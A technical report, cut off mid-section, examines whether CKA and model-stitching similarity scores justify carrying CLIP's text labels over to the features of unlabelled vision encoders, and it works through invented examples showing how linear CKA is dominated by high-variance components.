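# What CKA and model-stitching scores do and do not license for transferring text labels between vision models

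## Why labels are carried from one vision encoder to another

Label transfer describes in words what the internal features of an image-recognition network respond to. It takes labels from a network that is already linked to language, usually CLIP, and applies them to the features of a network that is not. This assumes that the two networks represent images similarly, and the evidence for that is often a high similarity score from centered kernel alignment (CKA) or model stitching.

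### Vision encoders and CLIP's shared space

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, produces 2,048 of them per image. Each number is an activation, and the part of the network that produces it is a unit or neuron. Training makes the list useful for a task, such as telling apart the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet photo collection, but it doesn't label the individual numbers. A person can guess what a number represents by looking at the images that give it the highest values. This is slow for thousands of numbers, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Many researchers therefore look for features among weighted sums of activations. A weighted sum corresponds to a direction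 in activation space, and a concept direction is one along which images score higher the more they show a given concept.

CLIP avoids the guessing because its training ties images to text from the start. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, both producing vectors with the same number of dimensions. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text (the cosine of the angle between their vectors). Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

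After enough of these steps, the embeddings of a phrase and a matching image point in similar directions. To find out whether a photo shows a dog, one embeds "A photo of a dog." with the text encoder, embeds the photo with the image encoder, and takes the cosine. Using only the names of the ImageNet categories, CLIP classified 76.2% of the test images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50 without any of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set. The text encoder thus works as a dictionary that returns a direction in image space for any phrase. Ambiguous words are a problem, however. Radford and colleagues found that "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine, and "boxer" the dog or the athlete.

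Names can apply to CLIP's internal features as well as to whole images. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a variant of CLIP and names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. As a check, it compares these words with the images that activate the feature most, and the two agreed for most features. This report calls a model whose features already have such names the labelled model, and the model that is to receive names the unlabelled model.

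### Encoders without a dictionary

Most vision encoders have no paired text encoder. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has names only for its 1,000 output categories, so it can't score how well a photo matches the phrase "in a tree". Meta trained its encoder DINOv2 on images without labels or captions, so the model lacks even category names.

An encoder trained only on images might still learn some link to words, because photographs contain shop signs and packaging. To test this, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, printed 200 category names onto background photos and measured how each word shifted the encoder's output, compared with a scrambled patch in the same place. They then ranked 1,000 image categories by how closely their average representation matched that shift. The right category ranked in the top ten for 0.5% of the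 words with the largest DINOv2 model and 85.5% with CLIP, compared with 1% by chance.

The two largest models in the DINOv3 family, DINOv2's successor, did much better, at 64.5% and 32.5%, although they too were trained without captions. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the cause is writing in the training images, which came mainly from public Instagram posts, but they do not settle the question. A model trained on images alone can therefore still have a link to words, though the link here concerns single printed words and is absent from DINOv2.

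Another option is to train a text encoder to match the vision encoder. *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes dino.txt, a text encoder trained to match DINOv2 while DINOv2's own weights stay frozen (unchanged). *DINOv3* (2025) does the same for the newer model and adds two trainable layers on top of the frozen encoder. This works, but it requires a corpus of captioned images and a new training run for each encoder. The text vectors also match the output of the added layers, so they are not direct labels for the frozen encoder's own features.

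### Two ways to borrow a name

Label transfer is cheaper. Its best-known form fits an alignment map, a linear or affine function that predicts the labelled model's activations from the unlabelled model's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) introduced it for CLIP in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They passed ImageNet training images through both encoders, which gave a pair of vectors for each image: $f_s(x)$ from the unlabelled model and $f_t(x)$ from CLIP's image encoder. They then chose the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the average squared error

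$$\lVert W^\top f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Once the map exists, any image that the unlabelled model has encoded can be mapped into CLIP's space and compared with CLIP's text embeddings. Fitting the map requires no captions, and the same map can be used for any phrase. Moayeri and colleagues mapped images from a ResNet trained without labels, then ranked the ImageNet categories by how similar their mapped images were to the phrase "in a tree". The top categories were things that often sit in trees. They kept the map affine because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the representations it maps.

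The other method works on single units and copies a name from one to its counterpart. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) introduced the matching procedure, which runs the same images through two networks and correlates every unit of one with every unit of the other, across images and across positions within each image. In that paper, a pair is kept only if each unit is among the other's five nearest neighbours, which removes one-sided matches. To cover several recognition networks at once, including a ResNet-50, DINO, MAE and CLIP, the procedure matches each of them to the same image generator and joins the results. This typically yielded around 50 shared concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses this rule, in a stricter form where each unit must be the other's single best match.

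In *Rosetta Neurons*, people identified the shared concepts by looking at example images, not by copying names between units. But if one unit of a matched pair already has a name, copying it to the other is an obvious next step.

Some newer methods match features across models during training. Thasarathan and colleagues train one sparse autoencoder on three vision encoders: DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from image-text pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list with only a few non-zero entries per image. Because the three encoders share one autoencoder, entry $k$ of the list is the same feature in all three by construction, and a name for it would apply to all three. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains the vectors that represent image patches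 to line up with the features of a language model's sparse autoencoder, which saves the work of labelling vision features separately.

An alignment map assigns a label to a direction that may combine all of the unlabelled model's activations, while unit matching assigns it to a single existing unit. Both methods require a concept correspondence, meaning that the matched features represent the same thing in the image.

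### Notation and two standard tools

We run the same $n$ images through both models. Let $X$ be the table of the unlabelled model's activations, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let $Y$ be the same table for the labelled model. The number of columns, $p$, may differ between the two. For example, 10,000 images and a ResNet-50 give an $X$ of 10,000 by 2,048. We center each column by subtracting its average, so if a feature averages 3.0 over the images and is 3.4 for one photo, the table entry is 0.4.

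With centered columns, the offset $b$ drops out and the alignment map is $Y \approx XW$. Let $t$ be CLIP's vector for "striped". The mapped images' scores against $t$ are $(XW)t = X(Wt)$. Comparing mapped images with the word is therefore the same as scoring the original activations along the direction $Wt$, apart from the rescaling by length in cosine similarity. Transferring the label through the map means taking $Wt$ as the unlabelled model's proposed concept direction for stripes.

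Principal components describe how the rows of $X$ spread out. The first is the unit-length direction along which the images differ most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each has an eigenvalue proportional to the variance along it. If a model had three components with eigenvalues 80, 15 and 5, the first would account for 80% of the variance, and in a set of half indoor and half outdoor photos it might well separate the two halves. Moayeri and colleagues report a close correspondence between the top components of different models. However, because variance measures only spread, a concept that appears in few images, or changes the activations little, can lie along a component with a small eigenvalue.

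A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read off a model's activations. One trains a linear classifier on the frozen activations of, say, 500 striped and 500 plain images, then measures its accuracy on new ones. But every concept needs its own labelled examples. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, given only the category names, did as well on ImageNet as a probe trained on the same features with 16 labelled images per category, which suggests how much labelling a dictionary can avoid.

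### From a high score to a borrowed name

CKA computes the similarity between every pair of images in each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't require fitting a map between the models, and it works when they have different numbers of features.

Model stitching joins the first part of one frozen network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the original, researchers consider the two representations compatible where they were joined.

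The argument for carrying labels over is that a high score means the two models represent images alike, so matched features stand for the same thing and the names carry over. Its steps appear separately in the literature. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) compared DINOv2's vectors for 5,000 photos with a text-only encoder's vectors for their captions and found a CKA of 0.72. When they shuffled a fifth of the pairs, the score fell to 0.46, and when they shuffled all of them, it fell to 0.01, so the agreement depends on which caption belongs to which photo. They call such spaces "semantically similar" and use the agreement to match captions to images. Moayeri and colleagues conclude from the success of their linear maps that different models represent inputs in relatively similar ways. Lu, Wang and colleagues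 (2025), whose survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* collects many CKA and stitching results, regard large pretrained models as strong candidates for transfer between images and text.

None of this evidence concerns a single named feature. A caption can be matched to a photo by the overall gist of the scene, and a CKA of 0.72 is a single score for all features across thousands of images. A higher CKA also doesn't guarantee that a model groups words by meaning. On the printed words tested by Gjølbye and colleagues, the largest MAE model, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, had a CKA of 0.54 with the caption-trained SigLIP 2. The largest DINOv3 model scored only 0.48, yet it grouped words by meaning and MAE did not. They attribute most of the agreement to letter shapes, which any image encoder can pick up.

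### What a wrong name does to an explanation or an audit

People act on these names. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use an alignment map to explain why a classifier made a prediction, so that users can judge whether it relies on sensible evidence and debug it if not. In one of their examples, the classifier predicts "cat", and the original method of Moayeri and colleagues explains the prediction with "cushions". When Yamauchi and colleagues translated only the features that contributed most to the decision, the explanation was "whisker spots". The photo did contain cushions, so the map may not have failed. But a developer who believed the first explanation would try to fix a reliance on cushions that the classifier may not have.

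A name can also be wrong because none of the available names fits the feature. Thasarathan and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that the other encoders they studied lack. CLIP may have no counterpart for such a feature, but a ranking of phrases by similarity still puts one first, with no sign that it fits poorly unless someone sets a threshold.

The most serious labelling mistake for an audit is a wrong name that fits nearly all the images anyone has looked at. One matched unit in *Rosetta Neurons* seemed to respond to hats, and the researchers saw that it was actually responding to the colour red only when they generated new images to excite it. An auditor checking whether a classifier's decisions depend on headwear might find a unit like this, with the label "hat" copied from another model, and establish that it has no influence on the output. That would rule out the classifier's use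 of red, but the auditor still would not know whether it uses hats.

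## What it means for two models to share a concept

Whether a transferred label is right depends on what the two matched features have in common, and researchers mean different things when they call two models similar. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives the example of one model that classifies birds by their song and another that classifies them by their appearance. Both may get the species right, but Smith and colleagues count them as different because they rely on different information. They also count two models that both work from photographs as different if one relies on the bird's shape and the other on its plumage.

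### Same function or same information

On this view, two representations are similar only if they capture the same patterns in the input. This matters because networks often learn shortcuts, which are rules that rely on accidental correlations in the training data and fail elsewhere. A comparison that can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule misses a difference that affects the models' predictions when the data change.

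In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) call two representations functionally similar if the models use them for the same or similar purposes. They argue that representations usable for similar purposes must "in some sense" encode similar information. They prefer this standard to comparing geometry because two networks could process information in analogous ways without having numerically similar activations. By this standard, the song model and the plumage model do share something, since both contain the information needed to tell the species apart.

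The researchers joined small image classifiers together and found that a layer of one network could replace almost any earlier layer of the other with little loss of accuracy. They had expected it to match only one or two neighbouring layers. The networks may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the receiving network may need only information about the class. Under a third explanation, which the researchers call the hacking hypothesis, the joining layer produces activations unlike those the receiving network normally gets, but they still lead to the right answer. When the researchers compared the activations directly, the differences slightly favoured the hacking hypothesis but were too small to settle the question.

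Smith and colleagues report successful stitches even between models that encode entirely different information. They attribute this to clustering. If each model places images of the same class close together, a simple layer can map one model's clusters to the other's, whatever property formed them.

Part of this disagreement goes away once the claims are written out. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define both kinds of similarity through conditional mutual information, which measures what one variable adds about another when a third is already known. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of an input $X$, and let $T$ be the answer to some task. The representations are functionally similar for $T$ if neither has any information about $T$ that the other lacks:

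$$I(Z_2; T \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; T \mid Z_2) = 0 .$$

Two models are representationally similar if their representations have the same information about the input $X$. They then also have the same information about every task whose answer $X$ determines. But two models can have the same information about one task $T$ and different information about $X$, because they can discard different details that $T$ doesn't require. So Hernandez and colleagues are right about a specified task, and Smith and colleagues are right that agreement on one task is little evidence of agreement about the rest of the input.

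Even the stricter definition doesn't determine which label a feature should get, because the information in a feature always depends on the distribution of images. If every bird with a broad bill were photographed on water, and no other bird were, a feature for the bill and a feature for the water would contain the same information about those photographs. We could only tell the two features apart with images of broad-billed birds away from water or other birds on water.

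The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, recounts a version of this argument that philosophers had in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's concepts by their positions in the brain's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same space. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell then compared positions relative to one another within each space, as CKA does. Fodor and Lepore replied that identical geometries can still mean different things. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness, and the two positions would match.

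*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two views of what gives a representation its meaning, holism and externalism. For a holist, meaning comes from a representation's relations to other representations, so matching geometry is shared meaning by definition. For an externalist, meaning depends on what in the world the representation corresponds to. Label transfer needs the externalist standard, because calling a feature "striped" is a claim about the image.

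### Four relations between two models

"The models share this concept" can mean at least four things. As before, $X$ and $Y$ are the centered activation tables of the unlabelled and the labelled model for the same $n$ images.

Two models have the *same arrangement* of a whole set of images if the inner products between every pair of images match up to a positive scale factor. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ lists these inner products for one model and $YY^\top$ lists them for the other, so the condition is $XX^\top = s\,YY^\top$ for some $s > 0$. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, so it is 1 when the condition holds. Real models score lower, so in practice the similarity of their arrangements is a matter of degree.

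*Shared readability* concerns one concept. Mark each image 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept is readable from both models if a linear probe on each predicts the mark for new images from the same source. The restriction to linear probes matters. Almudévar and Ortega use a measure called usable information, which compares the lowest loss that a permitted family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with and without the activations $Z$:

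$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) ,$$

where $C$ is the concept and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is that lowest loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, a concept that the model encodes in a strongly nonlinear way can be fully present and still score close to zero.

Two matched directions, one in each model, respond to the *same cue* if the same changes to an image raise or lower both scores, including on images where the cue appears without the features that usually accompany it. Transferring a label assumes this kind of correspondence between concepts. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that any meaningful measure of functional similarity should reflect reliance on similar cues, though they concede that there is no "oracle" notion of similarity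 to check a measure against.

Two features play the *same role* if changing each one, with the other activations in its layer held fixed, has the same effect on its model's output. This requires comparable outputs. CLIP produces a vector and a ResNet-50 produces 1,000 category scores, so one would have to pick a quantity that can be computed from both, such as a score for "duck".

### Why none of these guarantees the next

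Two models can arrange images similarly even when a concept is readable from only one of them. Suppose the labelled model has two uncorrelated features: one separates indoor from outdoor scenes and accounts for 95% of the variance, and the other responds to stripes and accounts for 5%. The unlabelled model has only the indoor-outdoor feature. Linear CKA is then $0.95/\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.999$, even though stripes can't be read from the unlabelled model. Similarity between the input images can also raise the score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that similar images tend to have similar activations in early layers even if the network's weights are random, so two untrained networks can get a high score.

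Two networks can also rely on different cues even when a category is readable from both and they arrange images similarly. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with one added pixel whose position gave away the category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. On test images with the pixel, the second network classified perfectly and the first did as well as on ordinary photographs, so the category was readable from both. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a relative of CKA that correlates the distances between images in two systems, gave the pair a score close to that of two normally trained networks. Without the pixel, the second network fell to near chance and the RSA score was low.

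To address the objection that nobody arranges pixels like this in real data, Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment in which they placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy, with animate things nearer to one another than to inanimate ones, and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. A network trained on those pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Texture and colour could follow the same hierarchy in ordinary photographs, since cats resemble dogs in both more than they resemble ships. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that such confounds explain any published score.

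Two models can contain the same feature without both using it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such a unit could respond perfectly to stripes, and a probe would find it, but removing it would not change the output. Even when networks do use their features, similarity scores can miss differences in how the networks work. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, used an extra training loss to change how the units of digit classifiers were organised. RSA and CKA did not change significantly, but the altered networks differed from the others in robustness to unfamiliar data and in their attribution patterns, which estimate what contributes to an output.

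A low score doesn't rule out transferring labels either. Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden activations of a digit classifier so that the activations for 1,024 training images, when plotted, formed a picture of two elephants. This didn't change the predicted class of any image in the training set. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes two small networks that both compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), even though the distances between hidden activations in one network are negatively correlated with those in the other.

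Braun and colleagues also tested linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression, the same operation as fitting an alignment map, predicts one network's activations from another's. In their linear networks, the fit was only slightly better on average between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. It depended mainly on how much task-irrelevant information each network retained, because a richer representation can predict a sparser one but not the reverse. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

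There is still some reason to expect trained networks to resemble each other. In the same analysis, the linear networks most robust to random noise in their weights all arranged the data in the same way, and the training data fully determined that arrangement. If training favours such solutions, for instance by keeping weights small, networks trained on the same task will tend to arrange images alike. But this similarity would not establish which cue a given feature follows when several are available.

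### The argument for carrying a label across

With these relations separated, the case for label transfer looks like this:

1. The similarity score between the two models is high.
2. So what the labelled model encodes about the concept can be read from the unlabelled model.
3. So the alignment map joins the right directions, pairing the labelled model's concept direction with the direction that encodes the same concept in the other model.
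4. So both directions follow the same cue.

Conclusion: the name applies.

Each step in this argument needs an assumption. The step from the score to readability assumes that losing the concept would have lowered the score noticeably. The stripes example shows that it may not. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, object to single scores for a related reason: they hide which concepts two models share. The step from readability to the right directions assumes that the fit picks out the concept, not something correlated with it. The last step assumes features that agree on the fitting images will also agree on others. Later sections test each step.

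Nothing in the argument concerns the feature's role. A name can be correct for a feature that the model ignores.

### An illustration: the bill and the water

The following case is invented, with simple numbers, to show how the argument can fail while all the usual checks succeed. Take 1,000 photographs of birds. Half the birds have a broad bill and half a pointed one, and half the photographs show water and half land. The two cues agree in 95% of them:

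| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bill | 475 | 25 |
| Pointed bill | 25 | 475 |

The labelled encoder has a feature $b$ that is $+1$ for a broad bill and $-1$ for a pointed one. The unlabelled encoder has no feature for bills, but has a feature $w$ that is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The two features agree on 95% of the photographs and disagree on 5%, so their correlation is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and $R^2$, the share of variance in $b$ that $w$ predicts, is 0.81. If these were the encoders' only features, linear CKA would also be 0.81. The best-fitting alignment map predicts $b$ as $0.9w$, and a probe for "broad bill" on the unlabelled encoder is right 95% of the time. Testing on held-out photographs wouldn't reveal that the encoder lacks a bill feature, because the same correlation holds in them.

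If the birds are photographed again so that each of the four combinations appears 250 times, the correlation between $b$ and $w$ is 0. The probe is then right only half the time, which is chance, because the label "broad bill" was attached to a water detector from the start. The map's mean squared error rises from 0.19 to 1.81, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average for every image.

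The map can go wrong even when the unlabelled encoder has a feature for the right concept. Suppose the encoder has a second feature that responds to the bill, with random noise of variance 1 added because bills are small and hard to see. On the original photographs, the least-squares map puts a weight of about 0.76 on the water feature and 0.16 on the bill feature, because water predicts $b$ more accurately there. The correlation between the map's prediction and $b$ rises slightly, to 0.92. On the balanced photographs it drops to 0.20, although the bill feature alone would reach 0.71.

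### What each use of a label requires

The mislabelled water detector can still be useful. Shared readability is enough for sorting images by class, provided that the images resemble those used for fitting. Someone who uses the detector to sort more photographs from the same collection into broad-billed and pointed-billed birds will be right 95% of the time, and may not mind that it responds to water instead of bill shape.

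In image retrieval, what the two models must share depends on the query. If a user searches for similar images with a photograph, the models need to arrange the collection similarly, at least near the query. If the user types "broad bill", the concept has to be readable along the mapped direction throughout the collection. When bill shape and background vary independently in the collection, that direction has to follow bill shape. A direction that detects water instead will systematically return pointed-billed birds on ponds and miss ducks on grass.

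Directions in two models can share a name only if they respond to the same cue. A name is a general claim about what a direction responds to, and people will apply it to images that nobody used for fitting or testing.

To explain a decision, the feature must respond to the same cue and must also have affected the decision. If the unlabelled classifier calls a photograph a duck and the explanation is "broad bill", the feature must respond to broad bills and must have raised the score for "duck". The "cushions" explanation of the cat photograph, from Yamauchi and colleagues, may have failed only on the second requirement. Researchers can measure a feature's role in the unlabelled model itself by changing the feature and watching the output. The two models therefore need to share that role only when someone carries over a finding about what the feature does. For example, if experiments showed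 that the labelled model's bill feature determines whether the model answers "duck" or "heron", applying that finding to the matched feature in the other model would require evidence that its label is right and that it plays the same role there.

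## Linear CKA and its dependence on a few dominant dimensions

By the linear CKA formula, losing a concept that accounts for little of the variance usually lowers the similarity score too little to notice. The first step in the argument for label transfer assumes that losing a concept would lower the score noticeably.

### Computing the score

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare the representations of neural networks. The calculation starts from the Gram matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ of the two centered activation tables. The entry for two photos is large and positive if both differ from the average photo in the same way, and negative if they differ in opposite ways. Both Gram matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, however many features each model has, so every entry in one has a partner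 in the other. Multiplying partners and adding up the products measures how well the matrices agree. Kornblith and colleagues use a simple identity for this sum:

$$\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$, which has one entry for each pair of features, one from each model. Because the columns are centered, each entry is proportional to the covariance of its two features. Agreement about pairs of images is therefore the same quantity as total squared covariance between pairs of features. Dividing by the size of each Gram matrix gives linear CKA:

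$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F} .$$

The result is 0 if no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other on these images.

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and linear CKA uses the inner product as its kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls off with distance. It gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used the linear kernel by default. Almost everyone else did the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) knew of only two publications that had applied a nonlinear kernel to neural networks. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still uses linear CKA to describe each vision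 encoder by its similarity to a pool of reference encoders, partly because the measure doesn't require choosing how many dimensions to keep.

### Rotation, scaling and stretching

Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same constant does not change linear CKA. A rotation, which here includes reordering or reflecting the units, turns $X$ into $XU$ for an orthogonal matrix $U$, and $XU(XU)^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator equally. But stretching one feature relative to the others does change the score.

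For comparing how readable a concept is, a measure that also ignores stretching seems the natural choice. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ turns $X$ into $XA$. The network's next layer can undo the change by applying $A^{-1}$ to its weights, which leaves the output the same. A linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights can undo it as well, so a concept is exactly as readable from $XA$ as from $X$.

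Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, has this property. It finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the images' scores correlate as strongly as possible, and then averages the correlations. The average does not depend on how much variance lies along each direction.

Kornblith and colleagues rejected this invariance, partly because it makes a similarity measure uninformative for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many features as there are images, an invertible matrix can turn its activation table into that of any other such layer, provided the rows of each table are linearly independent. A measure with this invariance therefore gives every such layer the same score. For a ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 features, the measure would need well over 2,048 images to be informative, and some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

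They also argue that scale is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components. The distances between images depend mostly on these components, and other methods use such distances successfully. Style transfer, for example, repaints a photo in the manner of a painting by matching a network's activations. A measure that ignored scale would give the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones.

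Any invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a rescaling of individual axes and another rotation. A measure that is unaffected by rotations and by rescalings of individual axes is therefore unaffected by every invertible linear map, so this family of measures allows no compromise between the two positions.

### The layer-matching test

CKA became popular because it passed a test that older measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network, each from different random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each layer of one copy, they picked the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted the pick as correct if both layers had the same position in the network. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

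Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. Linear regression reached 45.4%, and two versions of CCA reached 1.4% and 10.6%. Variants of CCA that drop minor directions or give them less weight did little better, at 9.9% to 15.1%.

The gap was specific to these networks. On transformers trained to translate English into German, all the measures did better than chance. Linear CKA found the right sublayer between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers took the activations. The better version of CCA found it between 87.8% and 95.3% of the time.

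The test has a more basic limit for label transfer, because its result would be the same even if each copy of the network had its own unrelated set of minor features. A measure passes if it scores layers at the same position as more similar than layers at different positions, and a few shared dimensions per layer could be enough for that.

### Influence grows with the square of the variance

To show what CKA adds to CCA, Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalue of the $i$-th component of $X$ and $\mu_j$ that of the $j$-th component of $Y$, and let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between these two components across the images. In this notation, their equation 14 is

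$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2 \, \lambda_i \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

CCA averages the squared correlations $r_{ij}^2$ with equal weight. CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. If a component has about the same variance in both models, its weight is roughly that variance squared, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts about a hundred times as much.

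In a hypothetical example, two models each have eleven components, one with variance 10 and ten with variance 1 each. The models share the large component exactly, but their small ones are unrelated, so half of each model's total variance of 20 is unshared. The numerator of CKA is $10 \times 10 = 100$, and each square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10 \times 1^2} = \sqrt{110}$. CKA is therefore $100/110$, or 0.91.

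If the models instead share all ten small components and their large ones are unrelated, half the variance is again unshared. But the numerator is now only 10, and CKA falls to 0.09.

| What the two models share | Linear CKA | Variance predicted by an alignment map | Mean squared correlation in CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large component only | 0.91 | 50% | 0.09 |
| The ten small components only | 0.09 | 50% | 0.91 |

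The middle column matters for label transfer because an alignment map is a linear regression. An appendix to Kornblith and colleagues' paper shows that regression weights each component by its unsquared variance in the model being predicted and ignores the variance in the model it predicts from. An alignment map would therefore miss half of the labelled model's variance in both cases, although CKA is ten times higher in one of them.

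The second example is closer to the size of a real encoder. The original model has 768 components, and the variance of the $i$-th is proportional to $1/i$. The altered model keeps the first twelve and replaces each of the others with an unrelated component of the same variance. The sum of $1/i$ up to 768 is 7.22, and the first twelve terms contribute 3.10, so the replacement removes 57% of the original variance. CKA depends on the squares of the variances. The sum of $1/i^2$ up to 768 is 1.644, and the first twelve terms contribute 1.565, so the CKA between the two models is $1.565/1.644$, or about 0.95.

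Both examples assume enough images that unrelated components have near-zero correlation. Outliers, small samples and the choice of images can also change the score.

The first component of the $1/i$ model has 14% of the variance but 61% of the weight in CKA. Davari and colleagues use the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, to estimate how many dimensions a representation effectively occupies. It is about 32 for this model. Applying the same formula to the squared eigenvalues, which CKA depends on, gives 2.5.

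### How steep the variance falls in real encoders

The $1/i$ model is a common kind of idealisation. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines a power-law spectrum as one in which the $j$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, so the $1/i$ model is the case $\alpha = 1$. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) found power-law behaviour in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B vision transformer.

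In some encoders, variance falls off more steeply across components. *The Devil is in the Frequency* (2022) estimated an exponent of 1.86 for MAE and 1.76 for a related model. With 768 components and MAE's exponent, the first component would have 56% of the variance, and replacing all the others would leave a calculated CKA of about 0.91.

Other spectra are much flatter. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured the spectrum of a 768-dimensional DINOv2 model on 100,000 ImageNet photos. It took 563 components to reach 90% of the variance, compared with 373 under the $1/i$ rule. The measurement used activations for individual image patches, taken after a normalisation step that may have flattened the spectrum, so a table with one row per image could look different. CKA reflects the amount of unshared variance better when the spectrum is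 flatter. If all 768 components had equal variance and two models shared only twelve of them, CKA would be 0.016.

The spectrum also changes from layer to layer. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reports relatively even spectra in CLIP's middle layers and DINOv2's later layers. A CKA of 0.9 can therefore be compatible with more missing concepts at one layer than at another, so it is hard to interpret without the eigenvalues.

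A feature's variance is also a poor guide to its importance to the network's task. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both had the same role at the output, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. If each lay along its own component, the easy feature would have about a hundred times the weight of the hard one in CKA. A network that had learned only the easy feature, and so only half of the task, could still get a high CKA score when compared with this one.

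### Deleting components and testing what remains

The examples so far show that CKA can stay high after most of a representation has changed, but not that the lost part contained anything useful, since the smallest components might be noise. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 units each. They deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and tracked the CKA between the full and reduced layers and the accuracy of a linear probe that classified sentences by sentiment.

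A deletion counted as detectable when it changed the CKA score by more than the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

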